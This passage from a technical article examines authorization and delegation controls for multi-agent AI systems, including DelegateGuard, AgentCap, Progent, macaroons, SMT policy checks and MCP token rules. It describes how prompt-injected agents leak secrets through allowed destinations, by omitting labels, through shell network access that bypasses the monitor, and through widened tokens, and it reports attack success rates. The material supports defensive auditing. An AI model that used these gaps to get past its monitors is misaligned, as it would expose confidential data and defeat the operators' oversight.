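A much simpler control might have done equally well by this measure. In a separate test with scripted agents, the leak rate was 0.73 without protection and 0.20 with either DelegateGuard or a fixed list of allowed destinations. DelegateGuard also blocked all ten of another set of cases that the fixed list let through. In five of these, an agent acted after someone had cancelled its task, and in the other five, an agent sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination.

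### Destinations that outsiders can see

The code reviews leaked because the agent's job was to post a comment in a repository that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues' Proposition 1 covers this situation. Suppose a monitor decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, but ignores the content and amount of the data. If it allows a destination that outsiders can see, some run will deliver secret content there with the monitor's permission.

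The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor allows. If the text is replaced with a secret and everything the monitor looks at stays the same, the monitor must allow the new message too, and anyone watching the destination can read the secret. In code review, the harmless message might be "check the length of this input", and the secret one might explain how to exploit an unpublished flaw. In both cases, the monitor sees the same agent posting the same kind of data to the same place.

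The proposition's claim that "arbitrary" secret content can get out this way is true only if labels can be wrong or missing. With reliable labels, an attacker can substitute only data that the grant already covers. The code reviewer's grant covered information about the unpublished flaw, so correct labels would not have helped. R's grant covers only web text, so although W can see the web addresses that R requests from W's site, R could send prices there only if the prices had lost their label.

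A filter that reads outgoing messages can catch what DelegateGuard misses. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this with 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agent's granted rights. DelegateGuard and the fixed list each let three leaks through, all in code review. A filter that blocked any message containing the secret let none through, but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending the confidential text to someone entitled to it. The researchers recommend combining grants with a content check and declassification, an explicit, trusted decision to release particular data. For code review, this could mean that a person approves each comment before the agent posts it.

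### Relying on the first grant and the labels

DelegateGuard ensures that no subagent exceeds the root grant, the first grant in the chain, but it cannot detect a root grant that is too wide. A trusted program called the adapter creates the root grant from the user's task. In an experiment, adding one outside address to the root grant "for convenience" let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. The other 15 involved revoked grants, so the monitor still blocked them. An auditor should therefore spend more time on the root grant than on any other and ask why each destination is there.

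Other mistakes made the system too strict. For example, a root grant without the right to transmit blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Users will report such a mistake quickly, but an extra destination may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

*DelegateGuard* is not entirely consistent about who controls the labels. In its design, the software that retrieves the data attaches the labels, and agents cannot remove them. But in the experiment with 26 attacks, agents were assumed to declare the labels on their own messages, and some of the attacks worked by leaving them out. An auditor needs to find out which is true of the system under review. Even if agents cannot remove labels, somebody has to decide what label a model's summary of a confidential document should have, a problem that FIDES and NeuroTaint approach in different ways.

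The monitor also controls only the actions that pass through it. If R has a shell, it may be able to open a network connection that bypasses the monitor. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend also restricting network access so that agents cannot reach outside hosts directly.

### When every grant is narrow enough

A set of grants can pass the containment check and still allow something the company wants to prevent. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, give the example of two agents that may each make one purchase. Each agent keeps to its limit, but together they make two purchases. If the task allows only one purchase, the system needs a shared count and must reserve the purchase before either agent pays, in case both try at once.

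Comparing fields separately also misses forbidden combinations. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a rule under which an agent may read sensitive data or publish, but not both. A list that contains both rights cannot express this rule. Likewise, O's grant covers company documents, R and M, but has no way to allow the documents to go to M and not to R.

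Zhu and Wang focus mainly on rights that an agent acquires during a task. Suppose a grant lets an agent start one cheap server that can only read data. The agent makes an allowed request, but the cloud provider starts the server with an administrator's credentials. The agent now has rights that appear nowhere in the delegation chain. Revoking the grant may not remove them, because the credentials can remain valid. Zhu and Wang propose holding back every new resource until a separate check has established what it can do. Their prototype accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but Zhu and Wang had defined these cases in advance.

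### Tokens that the holder can narrow

DelegateGuard keeps its grants in a central table. Another approach is to put the limits in the credential itself, so that a holder can narrow it without asking anyone. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a chain of codes. A server that knows a secret key $k$ computes a code for a token's identifier, and each holder can add a restriction $c_i$ by computing a new code from the last one:

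$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

HMAC is a standard function that combines a key and a text into a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. O could take a macaroon for sending e-mail, add "only to Ben" and give M the identifier, the restriction and $s_1$. M can add more restrictions, but it cannot remove "only to Ben" without $s_0$, which it cannot work out from $s_1$. The mail server recomputes the codes from $k$ and checks each restriction.

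This guarantees containment without a central table, as long as O does not also give M the original code. However, M's macaroon may keep working after O's task ends unless it has a short lifetime or the server checks whether someone has revoked it.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that combines signed tokens with central checks. The system issues each token for a particular agent, session, action, resource and declared intent, with an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. In the example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. An agent can delegate its token to another agent in the same session, and each delegator signs the new token. A gateway in front of the tools checks every signature in the chain and whether anyone has revoked any part of it.

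AgentCap narrows different things from DelegateGuard:

| | DelegateGuard | AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| A child's grant can narrow | purpose, labels, operations, destinations | number of calls, lifetime |
| A child's grant must keep | nothing in particular | the parent's action and resource |
| Delegation depth | must shrink | must shrink |
| Rule about recipients | must be on the grant's list | must have support in trusted context |

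If O's token allows sending e-mail, O therefore cannot limit it to Ben when delegating it to M. AgentCap instead controls recipients through provenance. A policy can mark an argument, such as the recipient, as sensitive, and AgentCap then rejects any value for it that comes only from untrusted content. It would accept Ben's address because the employee typed it, and reject W's because it appeared only on a web page. AgentCap makes this check when it issues a token, but the checks listed for the gateway do not include it. An auditor should therefore test whether M's arguments get the same check when M uses a token O delegated.

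The same method is harder to apply to `fetch_web`. If the policy marks the web address as sensitive, R cannot follow links it finds in search results. If the policy does not mark it, the web-address route stays open.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model. AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, it reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Unprotected GPT-5.4 followed a third of the attacks, whereas the older GPT-5.2 ignored all 20 in Shavit's pilot, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning.

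These figures measure per-call authorization and provide little evidence about delegation. The delegation evidence comes from small staged scenarios, in which AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in another session. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the benchmark's own tools and task descriptions. They fixed the policies before the test and did not write rules against particular attacks, but a company writing its own policies rarely has a complete list of what its employees will ask for.

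### Proving that one policy is no wider than another

DelegateGuard can compare grants easily because they mostly consist of finite lists. Many policies use patterns, ranges and exceptions, and nobody can test every possible e-mail address. A logic solver can compare such policies without trying each case. Let $P(x)$ mean that the parent's policy allows request $x$, and $C(x)$ that the child's policy does. The child's policy is no wider than the parent's exactly when no request satisfies

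$$C(x) \land \neg P(x)$$

The solver either finds such a request, which is a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

Suppose O's policy for sending e-mail has two rules:

1. Allow any address that ends in `@firm.example`.
2. Deny `press@firm.example`, which forwards messages to journalists.

A denial overrides a permission. Somebody proposes a policy for M that contains only the first rule. Let $E(x)$ mean that the address ends in `@firm.example`. The solver looks for an address that satisfies

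$$E(x) \land \neg\big(E(x) \land x \neq \texttt{press@firm.example}\big)$$

This is true for one address, `press@firm.example`. M's policy is therefore wider than O's, although every rule in it also appears in O's. Similarly, OpenCode's Plan agent could start a subagent without the denial that applied to the Plan agent itself.

If M's policy allows only `ben@firm.example`, the solver searches for an address that M may write to but O may not. Ben's address has the required ending and is not the press address, so no such address exists, and the solver has proved containment for every possible request.

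Amazon uses this method for cloud permissions. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS policies, including their wildcards, conditions and explicit denials, into formulas for a solver. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so some comparisons could take far too long, but AWS was running Zelkova many millions of times a day in 2018.

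Progent, a system that Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies solver checks to agents. Its policies are sets of rules about tools and their arguments. A language model can write a policy for the user's task and propose changes during the task, and a solver compares the old policy with the new one. This comparison matters because the model may have read an attacker's text before proposing the change. A change that only narrows the policy cannot give the attacker new authority, but any other change needs approval from someone the text could not have influenced.

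Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on the same 949 attacks with GPT-4o. Progent let through about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with AgentCap's 78%. They attribute the lower completion rate to policies that allowed only the argument values the model had predicted. An automatically generated policy can therefore be too narrow even if every change to it passes the solver's check.

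A solver's proof covers only the policies as written. If a policy allows M to run a shell command, the solver cannot determine what the command will do. The proof also does not show whether the parent's policy was reasonable.

### What MCP credentials can express

Most agents do not use DelegateGuard or AgentCap. If they connect to remote MCP servers, their credentials usually follow the protocol's authorization rules, where there are any. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes:

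| Revision | Main change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | no rules; developers decide |
| March 2025 | a framework based on the OAuth standard |
| June 2025 | clients must name the server a token is for |
| November 2025 | a new recommended way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | the older automatic registration becomes obsolete; clients must check which authorization server answered |

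The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 is still current. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned date for the next one.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers on the user's computer normally take credentials from the environment instead, where other programs under the same account may be able to read them. Many remote servers have no authorization. Wei and Xiong cite a May 2026 measurement in which 41% of 7,973 live servers offered tools without authentication. The researchers who made that measurement also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

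When a server does use authorization, each token has an audience, the server it is meant for. The client names that server when it requests the token, and the server must reject tokens meant for other servers. If W ran an MCP server and obtained a token for it, W could not use that token at the company's mail server.

The rules also forbid token passthrough, in which a server forwards the client's token to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to get a separate token for that service. Otherwise, according to Model Context Protocol, the second service may wrongly treat the token as already checked by the first, and its logs may show the wrong caller.

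Proxy servers can prevent the confused deputy attack described earlier by asking the user to consent to each client, instead of relying on a cookie from an earlier consent. Before contacting the outside service, the proxy must show the user which client is requesting access, what access it is requesting and where the token will be sent.

Tokens also have scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If an agent with that scope tries to change a file, the server can refuse and name the scope it needs, `files:write`. The client then asks the user to approve a new token. Under the specification, the client should request its earlier scopes as well as the new ones:

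$$T_{\text{new}} = T_{\text{old}} \cup T_{\text{required}}$$

This saves the user from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but it means a token's rights tend to grow during use. An assistant that fixes a build in the morning may summarise strangers' comments in the afternoon with a token that still grants write access. An auditor should therefore check the token an agent has after a day's work as well as the one it started with.

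The specification has no standard way for O to give M a narrower token. If O shares its own token, the server cannot tell M from O, because it works for anyone who has it. Soria Parra and Delimarsky acknowledged in *The New MCP Roadmap* (August 2026) that authorization still assumes a person will approve access in a browser. They listed standards for agent identity and delegation, and a way to tie a token to its rightful holder, as future work.

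Scopes also don't limit argument values. A server can require different scopes for different arguments, such as `mail:external` when a recipient is outside the company. But once the user has approved that scope for one organiser, the token works for every outside address. Wei and Xiong describe this as a loss in translation, in which the user's instruction to send a particular summary to Alice becomes a credential that allows sending mail. The server then checks only that the credential is valid.

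Other OAuth standards could carry more detail. Zhu and Wang mention Rich Authorization Requests, which put structured conditions in a request for access, and token exchange, which can represent delegation. The core MCP specification lists neither among the standards it adopts. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that the November 2025 revision had no standard rules for a call's purpose, the origin of its arguments or forbidden combinations of rights, and the July 2026 revision did not add any.

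The server can still enforce such limits itself. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the authorization server issues the token, and the MCP server decides whether its own policy allows the call. Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists it as a common mistake to rely on a token's scopes without this check. The trade-fair company therefore has to enforce the rule that M may write only to Ben, either in its mail server or in a monitor in front of that server. An auditor can test the rule by calling `send_email` with M's valid token and a recipient other than Ben.
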